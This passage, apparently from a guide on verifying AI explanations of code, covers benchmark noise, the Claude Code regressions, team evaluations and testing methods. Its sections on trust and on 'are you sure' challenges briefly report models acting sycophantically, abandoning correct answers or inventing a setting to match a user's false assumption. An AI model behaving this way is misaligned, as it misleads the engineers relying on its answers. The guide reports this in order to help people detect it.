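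The gains from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 (16.9 points) and from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra (13.7) are clearly real even by the 12-point threshold, as are those for GLM and Gemini Flash. The gain from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.4 (8.2) passes the 7-point threshold but not the 12-point one, and the gain from Opus 4.6 to 4.7 is right at the lower threshold. The changes from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 and from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 could be chance, and so could Opus 5's 4-point lead over GPT-6 Astra. The leaderboard used to make this uncertainty easy to see. In May 2026, Raghavendra and colleagues gave five entries the same rank, with scores from 40.8% down to 31.2%.

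Repeated runs don't always separate models with similar scores. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) ran seven models five times each on 100 tasks that involve changing unfamiliar codebases. Even so, the difference between Claude Opus 5.5 (67.3%) and GPT-6 Astra (63.7%) wasn't statistically significant. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.5%, 17 points below GPT-6 Astra, although the two were practically equal on the SWE Atlas questions. A model's ranking on code changes can therefore be a poor guide to how well it explains code, and vice versa.

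Changing the judge model can also change a score. Raghavendra and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 mark the same 30 answers five times, and it gave the same verdict all five times on 99.2% of the rubric items. Agreement corrected for chance was 0.98 between repeated runs of Opus 4.5, but only 0.74 between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The researchers advise naming the exact version of the judge and comparing only scores from the same version.

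### Questions that are hard for only one model

Two models with the same number of correct answers can fail on different questions. Mächtle, Serr and colleagues (2026) give an example from bug fixing in *Beyond Accuracy*. One system solved 234 tasks and another solved 230, but only 175 tasks were solved by both, leaving 59 that only the first solved and 55 that only the second solved. Some of this difference, but probably not all of it, is ordinary variation, since two runs of one system would also differ.

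In their own experiment, the researchers tested whether ordinary measures of code complexity can predict when a model will fail. They showed models a short Python program, an input and a possible output, and asked whether the program would produce that output. In effect, the right answer was no for half of these questions, because the researchers had swapped in the output from a different input.

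The researchers then tried to predict each model's successes in two ways. The first predictor used measures that programmers associate with difficult code, such as length and the number of branches. The second was a small language model that read the program, input and output and was trained on the target model's past results. They trained a separate predictor for each target model.

They scored the predictors by AUROC, the chance that a predictor rates a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The complexity measures reached 0.63, and the small language models averaged 0.86. So how complicated code looks to a person doesn't reliably predict whether a model will get it wrong, although longer programs were somewhat harder.

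The paper concludes that models have their own patterns of difficulty, based on suggestive but incomplete evidence. The measures that mattered most did vary between models, but the paper doesn't report whether a predictor trained on one model's mistakes would work equally well for another. If it did, the difficulty would be common to all the models. The programs were short exercises, and the models were much weaker than those of late 2026.

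Model rankings also vary within benchmarks that cover whole codebases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score in *SWE-QA-Pro*, but Gemini 2.5 Pro beat it by 41.5 to 38.4 out of 50 on pennylane, a quantum computing library. GPT-4.1 was very slightly ahead on hy, a programming language that runs on top of Python. There are only about ten questions per project, so some of these reversals must be due to chance. On SWE Atlas, Opus 4.7 was well ahead on security questions with 48.5%, but that is only about 16 passes in 33 attempts.

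JetBrains' *From Leaderboards to Model Profiles* (2026) similarly argues for comparing models on more than the number of tasks they solve, even when they run in the same agent. For a team with one large codebase, a model's average performance on other people's projects may matter less than its performance on that codebase.

### Changes under an unchanged name

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had gotten worse, although the model names had stayed the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product.

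On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default effort for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 from high to medium, because long periods of reasoning made the program appear frozen. Users could change the setting back, but most kept the default. Anthropic restored the high default on 7 April.

On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a change to save costs when someone resumed a Claude Code session after more than an hour. The change was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, but a bug deleted it again at every later turn, so Claude lost the record of why it had taken its earlier steps. If a programmer asked about some code and followed up after such a break, Claude could have seemed forgetful or repeated itself. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

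The third change, on 16 April, was an instruction to keep final responses to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more detail. When Anthropic later tested it more widely, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the instruction four days after adding it. Explanations may have suffered more, because the best agents on SWE Atlas write answers of more than 1,200 words, and an answer that needs 12 facts about a mail server is hard to fit into 100. But Anthropic describes only a loss of coding quality and gives no separate figure for explanations.

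All three changes affected Claude Code but not the API, which other programs use to call the model directly. The same release could therefore give worse answers in one product than in another on the same day.

Anthropic's own checks missed the problems at first. According to InfoQ (2026), employees were using different versions of the program, the bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and the company's evaluations were too narrow to detect a 3% drop. A public benchmark with a 5-point margin wouldn't have shown such a drop either.

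InfoQ also describes an outside audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 saved Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first. That matters for explanations too, since an agent that has read less code has less to base an answer on. Anthropic's account describes similar symptoms but doesn't confirm everything in the audit.

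Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing exact dates and causes. When a company doesn't publish these, its users can't tell whether a sudden run of bad explanations comes from a changed default, a bug or bad luck.

### Comparing releases on a team's own code

A team can compare models on its own code by asking each one a fixed set of questions whose answers the team already knows. Some companies and projects run similar tests for code changes. Databricks (2026), a data company, compared coding agents on its own codebase of several million lines, and the Ruby on Rails project publishes results for each new model on its 21 tasks. The same approach should work for explanations.

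Good questions are ones whose answers someone has already established, such as questions about a past bug or one a colleague asked during a code review. Here are some invented examples for the online shop.

| Question | What a correct answer must contain | How the team knows |
|---|---|---|
| What does a non-member pay for shipping on a 50-dollar order? | 5 dollars, although the comment suggests it is free | Someone ran the function |
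| Does the free-shipping limit apply before or after tax? | After tax, because another file adds the tax first | The programmer who fixed a bug there |
| Which setting turns on same-day delivery? | There is no such setting or feature | The shop has never offered it |
| Why did some customers pay twice last spring? | The payment page sent the order again after a timeout | The report on the incident |

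The question about same-day delivery is useful because it contains a false assumption, and a model that tends to agree with the user may invent a setting to match it. The question about the 50-dollar order tests whether the model follows the comment or the code. For the last question, the team should give the agent a copy of the codebase from before the fix and no access to the incident report. Otherwise it may find the answer in the project's history.

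The team then needs to keep everything except the release the same, including the copy of the code, the scaffold version, the effort setting and any instruction files. Ruby on Rails runs every model at its maker's default effort, which reflects what most users get, but a change to the default can then look like a change in the model. It helps to rerun the old release on the same day as the new one. If the old release also scores worse than it did last month, the cause is probably the product or the grading.

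The grader should check each answer fact by fact, without knowing which release wrote it. An LLM judge can do the first round of grading if the team uses the same version throughout and checks some of its verdicts by hand. The team should count refusals separately. A few follow-up questions in sessions that have been idle for a while are also worth asking, because a test made only of questions in new sessions would have missed the March 2026 bug.

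A small set of questions can detect only large differences between releases. The most informative questions are those that one release gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose there are ten of these. If the new release wins nine and loses one, two equally good releases would produce a result that lopsided only about 2% of the time. If it wins seven and loses three, they would do so about a third of the time, so the team has learned very little. Asking each question three times and taking the majority result makes the comparison steadier, but doesn't replace having more questions.

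The set also becomes less useful for comparing models as they improve. In the Rails results of September 2026, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 each completed 92% of their runs, so a better model could score only slightly higher. Opus 5 still cost more ($120 against $75 for all 63 runs) and typically took longer per run (9.7 minutes against 5.4). A team whose questions have become too easy can add ones that recent models got wrong in daily work, as long as it also reruns the old release on them.

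## How do engineers check an explanation by reading the code?

Engineers split the explanation into separate claims and read the code to check each one. This is slow, and people are worse at it than they think. In a 2026 experiment, programmers accepted about half of the false statements they were shown about short functions. Asking the model whether it is sure, or asking a second model, is quicker but also has problems.

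### A real line that doesn't support the claim

Suppose a programmer asks whether an online shop ever charges its members for shipping. The assistant answers, "Members never pay for shipping (`fees.py`, line 3). The shop made it free to encourage repeat orders."

This short answer contains one claim about behaviour and one about a reason, and they need different checks. Vague claims must be made specific before anyone can check them. "The fee logic takes membership into account" would be true of almost any version of the code, so the programmer should ask for a claim that could be false, such as "a member with a 30-dollar order pays nothing", along with the file and line number if they are missing.

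Line 3 of `fees.py` is `if member or total > 50:`, and the next line returns 0, so the reference is real and the code there does let members off the fee. But the claim is about the whole shop, and line 3 only shows what happens when `member` is true. The first line of the function sets `member` to false unless the calling code supplies a value, so the claim also depends on the calling code.

So the next step is to find every place that calls the function. Most code editors can list them, and this invented shop's code has two.

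```python
# checkout.py, line 88
fee = shipping_fee(total, customer.is_member)

# phone_orders.py, line 41
fee = shipping_fee(total)
```

The website passes on the customer's membership, but the phone system doesn't. A member who places a 30-dollar order by phone pays 5 dollars for shipping, so the claim is false. A search like this can miss callers, because a program can also reach a function under another name or through a settings file, so finding no callers doesn't prove that none exist.

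It also helps to follow one real input through the code from start to finish. The programmer could take a phone order from a member, write down the total and the value of `member` at each step, and compare the result with the customer's receipt. *AI Can Find the Code. It Didn't Know How the System Worked* describes a failed repair to Jenkins that this check could have caught. The agent was adding expiry dates to access tokens, which are passwords for programs. It wrote code to handle the dates but never changed the function that receives the web request, so Jenkins silently ignored any date a user entered. Someone who read only the new code would conclude that tokens now expire, but following one date from the web form would show where it disappears.

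To check the claim about repeat orders, the programmer needs the change history. Git, the tool most projects use to record changes, can show who last changed each line, when, and with what message. The message may include the reason or refer to a discussion. If the last change only tidied the spacing, the programmer has to look at earlier changes. If the reason isn't in the history, the claim remains unverified, and asking a colleague is probably the best option.

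Engineers can use a debugger to answer questions that reading the code leaves open. It pauses a running program at a chosen line and shows the value of each variable, along with the chain of calls that led there. If the programmer pauses at line 3 during a phone order, the debugger will show that `member` is false and that the call came from `phone_orders.py`. But it shows only one run, and pausing changes the timing, so a bug that charges customers twice when two requests arrive close together may not occur under the debugger.

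### How code auditors approach a new codebase

Code auditors look for security flaws in other people's software, often in a new codebase every week. For *Understanding Codebase like a Professional! Human–AI Collaboration for Code Comprehension*, Gao, Xue and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people with auditing experience. Six of them audit smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and are very hard to correct after release. Some firms in this field allow only 48 hours for an audit.

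The auditors read from the general to the specific. They skim the documentation to learn what each part is for, then work out how the parts fit together and how data moves between them. Then they read the important functions, and finally individual lines. One auditor leaves a note at any suspicious spot and comes back to it after finishing the overview. Another asks ChatGPT which functions use a variable and which ones modify it, then reads those functions. This is a good question to ask an AI because engineers can check most of the answer with a plain text search.

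The interviewees found ChatGPT useful for explaining single pieces of code, but less useful for explaining relationships between files. The interviews took place in 2024, before coding agents could search a codebase well, so these complaints may be out of date, though the order in which the interviewees read code probably still applies.

Gao and colleagues then built CodeMap, which uses a language model to draw a clickable map of a codebase. All nine experienced developers who tried it found it useful for understanding code, and seven said the same of ChatGPT. However, the trial mostly measured opinions, and the maps could be incomplete. With GPT-4.1 and five rounds of refinement, the map of a 130-file project scored 99% for including the right files, but the map of a 668-file project scored only 27%. On large projects, engineers can check for missing files by comparing the AI's overview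 with the actual list of files.

### What programmers say about trust

About half of programmers (49.7%) use AI to understand or get started on a new codebase, according to Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026). The figure comes from Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), which drew 30,903 responses.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify it | 48.0% |
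| I trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| I don't trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |

Stack Overflow adds up the answers that express some trust, gets 87%, and calls this a huge increase from 31% the year before. The comparison is misleading because the 2025 survey offered different answer choices. In 2025, 46% said they didn't trust the accuracy of AI output, according to ITPro's *84% of software developers are now using AI*. Someone who said that could choose "when I can easily verify it" in 2026 without having changed their mind.

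The trust question also doesn't measure how often people check, and there seems to be no good figure for that. Respondents want to be able to check, since 93% consider it at least somewhat important for AI to cite its sources. For specific answers, they look to colleagues (72%), the code (63%) and documentation (60%), according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026).

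Smaller studies suggest that checking is common but uneven. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), developers said they turned to AI first to understand unfamiliar code, and their work had shifted from writing code towards verifying it. *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) found that developers often "trust but verify", but accept suggestions more readily when a task is either very familiar or very unfamiliar. This makes sense for familiar tasks, since an expert can judge a suggestion quickly, but it is worrying for unfamiliar ones, because people who don't know a codebase are the least able to notice a mistake about it.

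### How well people catch false claims

The best evidence on this comes from *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026). An assertion is a line of code expressing a condition that should always be true, in this case about a function's result. Because an assertion is a precise claim, judging one is a lot like checking a single sentence of an explanation. In the experiment, 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professionals, each judged up to ten assertions written by a model. About half of the assertions were wrong.

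The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions, but also 51% of the wrong ones, about as many as if they had tossed a coin. They could tell correct assertions from wrong ones somewhat, but leaned towards accepting both. They rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or not. More experienced programmers did no better.

One of the functions returns the values that two lists have in common, each only once. With the lists `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]`, it correctly returns `[1]`, but an incorrect assertion expects `[1, 1]`. 10% of the participants who saw this assertion noticed the problem. The mistake is easy to miss when reading, but trying a list with a repeated value exposes it immediately.

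Kaufman and Murali also had ten programmers think aloud while judging five assertions each. When the programmers relied at least partly on intuition, they were wrong in 7 of 12 cases. They often looked for a counterexample, but mostly after they had begun to doubt the assertion. Looking for one before deciding would be better. For "members never pay for shipping", an engineer would ask which member might have to pay, and so find the phone orders.

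Written explanations of the assertions didn't improve accuracy overall, even when they were exactly right. People given vague explanations were less accurate than those given exact ones, and more confident than those given none (4.25 against 3.99).

The functions were short and all the relevant code was on the screen, so claims about a whole codebase are probably harder to judge. But the participants also had little at stake, and an engineer about to change a payment system may well be more careful.

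In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students add features to an unfamiliar web application of about 3,800 lines, first without GitHub Copilot and then with it. With Copilot, the students completed the first part of the task in half the time and passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests, up from 4.2. Their scores on questions about the existing code didn't improve (52% without Copilot, 48% with it), even though they had already spent half an hour in the application by the second round.

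While using Copilot, the students who understood the code better went from writing code back to looking at it 10.8 times on average, compared with 2.3 times for the others. They spent 8% of their time reading Copilot's responses, compared with 24% for the others. Checking may have helped them understand, or stronger students may check more. With only 15 students, the study can't show which. It also measured Copilot as a tool for writing code, and most of the students didn't use it to explain anything.

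### Asking the same model whether it is sure

Asking a model "Are you sure?" gives it no new information about the code. Models also tend to agree with the user (sycophancy), so they may treat the question as a hint that they were wrong. *Not One Belief* (2026) tested this on short factual questions. Challenges that added no information made models abandon correct answers, and neither challenging the models nor asking again corrected wrong answers.

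*Room to Reconsider* (2026) found a more encouraging result, that an empty challenge could lead a model to correct itself when it had room to reason before replying. The two results may be compatible, since a model that must answer in a few words can't do much except keep its answer or give in. A coding agent has even more room to reconsider because it can reopen the files. But neither experiment tested questions about codebases.

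Challenging a model's claims may not help much, even if it retracts wrong claims somewhat more often than right ones. In a hypothetical example, 80 of 100 claims are right, and when challenged, the model retracts 30% of the right claims and 40% of the wrong ones. It retracts 24 right claims and 8 wrong ones, so three quarters of the retractions are mistakes. Of the 68 remaining claims, 12 are wrong, or about 18%, compared with 20% before the challenge.

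Asking the AI for evidence is more useful than asking whether it is sure. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) advises people to ask questions without suggesting an answer and, on open and moral questions, to request evidence instead of a verdict. The second suggestion seems to suit code even better, because the programmer can open the evidence. "Are you sure members never pay?" might only get an apology, but "List every call to `shipping_fee` and the arguments it passes" would reveal the phone orders.

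### Asking a second model

A second model's opinion is most useful when the two models' mistakes are independent, meaning that one model is no more likely to be wrong about a claim when the other is. Suppose each model is wrong about 10% of yes-or-no claims. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time and both are right 81% of the time, so when they agree, they are wrong about 1.2% of the time. If instead each model is wrong about half of the claims the other gets wrong, both are wrong 5% of the time and both are right 85% of the time. When they agree, they are then wrong about 5.6% of the time, which is still better than the 10% error rate of one model alone.

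No study seems to have measured whether models make the same mistakes when explaining codebases, but research on related tasks consistently finds that they do. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 problems and combined the programs by majority vote. A vote among three programs achieved only 43% of the improvement that independent errors would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, the figure fell below 30%.

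Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, got a more favourable result from a similar test. They ran 48 programs, written from one specification using different combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Even so, a vote among three programs failed on 131 inputs, compared with an average of 387 for a single program.

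Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Misleading code can cause shared errors in explanations in the same way. The comment in `shipping_fee` is wrong about the result for a 50-dollar order, and two models that rely on it will make the same mistake, even if their training was very different.

Outside programming, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often choose the same wrong answer, especially if they come from the same company or are both accurate. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

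Agreement between two models is therefore weak evidence that a claim is true. Disagreement is more useful, because at least one model must be wrong and the programmer knows which claim to look up. It makes sense to choose a second model from a different maker and ask it the original question without showing it the first answer, since it might otherwise just agree.

### Choosing which claims to check

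Participants in the assertion experiment needed about two minutes per judgement, with all the code in front of them. At that rate, checking 30 claims would take an hour, and claims that involve several files would take longer. Mohammad and colleagues spent 12 hours on each rubric, which shows how long thorough checking can take. An engineer who checks every claim may save no time compared with reading the code without an assistant.

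A check is worth making if p × d × L is greater than c, where p is the chance that the claim is wrong, d is the chance that the check reveals the error, L is the time lost by acting on a wrong claim, and c is the time the check takes. If 10% of claims are wrong and a five-minute reading catches half of the errors, the reading is worth doing when acting on a wrong claim would waste more than 100 minutes. Nobody knows these numbers exactly, but the time lost to a mistake varies so much between claims that rough guesses are often enough.

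| Claim about the shop | Cost if it is wrong | Sensible check |
|---|---|---|
| "The shipping code is in `fees.py`" | A minute in the wrong file | Open the file |
| "Only the website uses `shipping_fee`" | A change could break phone orders | Search for callers |
| "Nothing reads the `old_fees` table any more" | Deleting it could lose data | Search, read the history, look at the database's own log and ask a colleague |
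| "Members ship free to encourage repeat orders" | None, unless someone is changing the policy | Leave it unverified |

Claims that use words like "only", "never" or "nothing" are worth checking, because a single exception makes them false and the exception is usually in a file the assistant didn't cite. Claims that confirm what the programmer already suspected are also worth checking. The survey answers suggest that many programmers already choose what to check in roughly this way, since they trust AI more when the stakes are low or checking is easy. But they may check the easy claims and skip a harder one that matters more.

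### A rough explanation as a guide to where to read

Some programmers would say all this checking is unnecessary, because they use the explanation only to find the right files, which they then read themselves. One of the students in the Copilot study used it this way, to "help search through" the codebase. A partly wrong answer can still save an hour of searching, and readers will correct many of its mistakes when they read the files.

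In the RepoProbe study, only about a fifth of weak answers failed mainly because they missed the relevant files, so even a poor explanation often points to the right ones. People also seem to understand code better when they can see the explanation next to it. In an experiment summarised in *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025), programmers answered 90.2% of questions about some code correctly when short AI explanations appeared beside it, and 65.0% when they used a chatbot in the editor. Both groups had AI help, and the code was new, so the result doesn't show that explanations of old code help more than reading it unaided.

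But an explanation used as a guide is only safe for people who read the code it points to, and it can't point to a file the assistant missed. In the shop, the explanation led to `fees.py`, but the mistake was in `phone_orders.py`. So even someone who uses an explanation only as a guide should run one search of their own before changing anything.

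## How can a test check an explanation?

A test checks a claim in an explanation by running the code to see whether it does what the claim predicts. This works well for clear claims about behaviour and often takes only a few lines of code. Language models can also write the tests, but in studies so far these automatic checks either missed most errors or raised many false alarms.

### From a claim to a test

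Suppose an assistant tells a programmer that in an online shop, "orders of 50 dollars or more ship free". To test this, the programmer restates it as "when X, the code does Y", where X is an input the programmer can supply and Y is behavior the programmer can observe, such as returning a value or raising an error. Here, the claim becomes "when a non-member's total is 50 dollars, `shipping_fee` returns 0".

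The best test inputs are ones for which a plausible but wrong explanation would predict a different result, such as a total of exactly 50 dollars in this case.

| Claim | When X, the code does Y |
|---|---|
| "Orders of 50 dollars or more ship free" | When a non-member's total is 50 dollars, the fee is 0 |
| "The limit applies after tax" | When the goods cost 48 dollars and the tax is 4 dollars, the fee is 0 |
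| "The fee logic takes membership into account" | Too vague to restate without guessing |
| "The shop wants members to order more often" | Not a claim about behaviour |

The programmer then writes the test from the claim, preferably without looking at the code again. Someone who has just read the code may use the result it will give as the test's expected result, and the test would then pass even if the explanation was wrong.

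```python
from fees import shipping_fee

def test_non_member_with_50_dollar_order_ships_free():
    assert shipping_fee(50) == 0
```

The word `assert` makes the test fail if the condition after it is false. When the programmer runs this test with pytest, a common tool for running Python tests, it fails with the message `assert 5 == 0`. The function returned 5, so the claim is wrong about what the code does, though the shop may still have meant to ship these orders free. The explanation is the oracle here, so a failure shows only that the explanation and the code disagree.

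Tests can also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the claim.

| Result | Likely meaning | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| The test passes | The claim holds for this input | Try another input where it might not hold |
| The code gives a different value | The claim is false, or the test misstates it | Compare the test with the wording of the claim |
| The code stops with an unexpected error | A file or setting is missing, or the explanation left out an error case | Read the error message |
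| The test doesn't run at all | The test uses a wrong name or the wrong kind of input | Fix the test, and look up any name that came from the explanation |

A test also has to check the same behavior the claim describes. "Members never pay for shipping" is false in this shop because the phone system doesn't pass on the customer's membership, but a test that calls `shipping_fee(30, member=True)` will still pass. The claim is about the whole shop, so the test should place a phone order for a member and check the final charge. This takes more work because the test needs an invented customer and perhaps a temporary database.

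*CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from Apache Commons Lang, a widely used Java library. Its function `startsWithAny` checks whether a text begins with any of several other texts. According to its documentation, the function ignored capitalization. It should therefore return true when the text is "HELLO World!" and one of the others is "hell", but it returns false.

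This would have been hard to spot by reading the function, because the comparison happens several calls further down. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 mini whether the documentation and the code disagreed, it usually answered no. The library's developers later fixed the documentation by changing one word.

Kaufman and Murali found that programmers are poor and overconfident judges of assertions written by a model, so it is important to run the test and not just read it.

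### Characterization tests

Sometimes it is easier to record what the code does first, then compare the explanation with the record. Programmers call a test that records existing behaviour a characterization test. The name comes from Michael Feathers's book *Working Effectively with Legacy Code*, which defines legacy code as code without tests. Such code is risky to change because nobody can tell whether a change has broken something. In an earlier article, Feathers (2002) called groups of these tests "test coverings" and used them to keep the behaviour of old code the same while programmers changed it bit by bit.

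In *Characterization Testing*, Feathers demonstrates the method on `formatText`, a messy Java function that seems to remove formatting tags from text. Feathers names the first test `x` because the function's behavior is still unknown. The test passes in "plain text" and expects `null`, a placeholder that is almost certainly wrong. It fails, and the error message shows that the function returned "plain text". Feathers copies that value into the test as the expected result and renames the test `doesNotChangeUntaggedText`.

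Another of these tests records that the function turns `<>` into an empty string. Feathers says that whether this is a bug depends on the context. Users may even rely on behaviour that looks like a mistake. Early in his career, Feathers fixed a bug, and users complained because they had thought of it as a feature.

A programmer can check an explanation by making a few such recordings and writing down what the explanation predicts for each one.

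| Call | What the code returns | What "orders of 50 dollars or more ship free" predicts |
|---|---|---|
| `shipping_fee(49)` | 5 | A fee |
| `shipping_fee(50)` | 5 | 0 |
| `shipping_fee(51)` | 0 | 0 |
| `shipping_fee(20, member=True)` | 0 | A fee |

The second row shows the error at 50 dollars. The last row shows an omission. The explanation doesn't mention members, so a test written only from the explanation would probably have missed this.

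*METAMON* (Lee, An and Yoo, 2025) automated this approach. A tool called EvoSuite generates tests that record what a Java function does now, and a language model judges whether each recorded result agrees with the function's documentation. In one example, the researchers planted a bug in a function that should extract the first part of a name. Given "line.separator", it returned "ine", although the documentation implies it should return "line". To get more consistent answers, they asked the model several times about each test and about its opposite ("the result is not 'ine'").

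About 72% of the results the system flagged contradicted the documentation, and it found 48% of all the contradictions. The contradictions came from small artificial changes to the code, so they may not resemble the mistakes in a typical AI explanation.

A characterization test can end up checking nothing, for example if it accidentally compares a value with itself. Feathers's recipe protects against this by starting with an expectation that should fail. Mark Seemann (2025) points out in *Empirical characterization testing* that the programmer then edits the test to make it pass, and could break it while doing so. Seemann sometimes writes the expected result straight away, sees the test pass, then deliberately breaks the code to check that the test fails.

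A programmer can also check a test of an explanation by breaking the code on purpose. If a test of "members ship free" passes, the programmer can delete `member or` from the condition in `shipping_fee` and run the test again. If it still passes, it may be using an 80-dollar order, which ships free anyway. In an example from a restaurant booking system, Seemann had one test with three checks, so he broke the code in three ways and read each error message to make sure the right check had failed. Working in a copy of the project is safest, because the broken code can't end up in the real one.

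### Property-based tests

An ordinary test uses one input, but many claims are about all inputs of some kind. In a property-based test, the programmer writes a rule and a tool searches for an input that breaks it. QuickCheck made the method popular in Haskell in 2000, and Hypothesis is the best-known tool for Python. Here is the claim about 50-dollar orders as a property-based test.

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

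@given(st.integers(min_value=50, max_value=10_000))
def test_orders_of_50_or_more_ship_free(total):
    assert shipping_fee(total) == 0
```

The `@given` line makes Hypothesis generate whole numbers from 50 to 10,000. By default, it tries about 100 of them. If one breaks the rule, Hypothesis looks for the simplest input that breaks it, so here it should report `total=50` without the programmer having to guess that value.

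A test can check some rules even if nobody knows the right answer for any particular input. For example, to check that "adding an item to an order never raises the shipping fee", a test can compare the fees the same function returns before and after an item is added. If an explanation claims that one function saves an order to a file and another reads it back, a test can save and reload many generated orders and check that each one is unchanged.

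In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.1, look for such rules in 100 Python packages. They told it to test only properties stated in the code's documentation or comments, or implied by how other code uses it. The agent was therefore checking claims about code, although its purpose was to find bugs.

One claim concerned NumPy, the main Python library for numerical work. A function that draws random numbers from the Wald distribution should never return a negative number, but rounding errors sometimes made it do so. Someone testing a few ordinary inputs by hand would probably have seen only positive numbers. NumPy's maintainers accepted a fix.

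The agent wrote 984 bug reports for about $5.56 each. After leaving out the lowest-scoring fifth, two of the researchers reviewed a random sample of 50 and found that 56% described real bugs. Their first judgements agreed only modestly more than chance (0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so even experts may find it hard to tell whether a failing test shows a bug.

Some of the false alarms would have revealed real errors in an explanation, even though the code had no bug. The agent assumed that `easter()`, a function in the package python-dateutil, always returns a Sunday. The test failed for one of the calendars the function supports, and the maintainers replied that this was intended. An explanation that made the same assumption would have been wrong. Similarly, `LookupDict` in the package requests is named after the dictionary, Python's standard lookup table, and builds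 on its code, but doesn't behave like one. A maintainer had already explained that it wasn't meant to, so an explanation that described it as an ordinary dictionary would also have been wrong.

### Document testing

In *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024) introduced document testing, in which a language model writes tests from a description without seeing the code. They first measured how often AI descriptions were wrong, using 540 comments that three models wrote for 180 public functions from Java projects. One of the researchers compared every comment with the code, the functions it calls and the original programmer's comment.

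The researchers counted a comment as inaccurate if any statement in it was false. At least half of the comments by StarCoder, an open model, were inaccurate, as were about a third of GPT-3.5's and a fifth of GPT-4's. These models are old, and the researchers chose functions with long original comments. Such functions may be harder to describe than most.

They then tried nine existing methods for spotting bad comments on 141 comments written by GPT-3.5. Some were models trained to detect when comments and code disagree, and some measured similarity between texts, including BLEU. The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 whether the comment matched the code, with and without reasoning first. None of the nine had a statistically significant relationship with accuracy. Their p-values ranged from about 0.16 to 0.75, above the usual threshold of 0.05. A sample of 141 comments could be too small to detect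 a weak relationship, but it should have been enough to identify a method that worked well.

Kang, Milliken and Yoo sorted GPT-3.5's errors into four types.

| Type of error | Example from the study | Can a test catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong intent | The comment allows every compression method on a list, but the programmer's comment names only four | Usually not |
| Invented reference | The comment mentions a function `addOption` that doesn't exist in the relevant classes | Not by its behaviour, but a text search would |
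| Missing context | The comment claims that a returned object contains its start and end positions, which it doesn't | Often |
| Misread code | The comment claims that a function raises an error for certain numbers, but it returns "not a number" | Often |

The last two types were more common, which is encouraging for testing. The boundary isn't perfectly sharp, because a test that tried every listed compression method might well show that the comment about them is wrong, even though the researchers class it as an error of intent.

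The model that writes the tests gets the comment and the function's signature, meaning its name and inputs. It also gets the name of the class, instructions for creating the objects it needs and an example of an existing test. It doesn't get the function's code, because the tests might then follow the code instead of the comment. The model first lists the comment's testable claims in the form "WHEN [condition], THEN the method does [behavior]". It then writes three tests for each claim. Tests that don't compile are ignored.

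According to one comment in JFreeChart, a library for drawing charts, a function returns `null` if it doesn't recognise a column's name. The model wrote a test that called the function with the name "UnknownCol" and checked that it returned `null`. The function raised an error instead. A programmer who sees this failure knows which part of the comment is wrong and can run the test again to confirm it.

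Tests from accurate comments passed significantly more often than tests from inaccurate ones. The researchers turned each comment's test results into a score and used AUROC to measure how well the scores separated accurate comments from inaccurate ones. The best AUROC was 0.67, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Rejecting every comment below a certain score could remove 46% of the inaccurate comments while keeping 72% of the accurate ones. These figures exclude comments with errors that a test couldn't be expected to catch.

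That is better than the nine older methods, but it is still not a good filter. Suppose that 20 of 100 comments are inaccurate. The cut-off removes about 9 of them, along with 22 accurate comments. Of the roughly 70 that remain, 11 are inaccurate, so the error rate falls only from 20% to 16%. The individual failures seem more useful than the score, because they show a programmer where to look.

Accurate comments sometimes led to failing tests. In one case, a comment said that a function was no longer supported and might be removed in future. The model wrote a test for something the comment didn't say, that calling the function would have no effect. The function still worked, so the test failed. In another case, nearly all the tests failed because they needed a data file that was missing. Better preparation could prevent some failures of this kind. *Spec-Driven PBT* (2026), for instance, instructs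 its agent to start a local database when a property needs one.

A programmer can do the same with a coding assistant by opening a new session without access to the code, pasting in the explanation and the signatures, and asking for the "when, then" claims before asking for any tests. Reading the list takes a minute and would expose an invented claim like that one.

### How much each result should count

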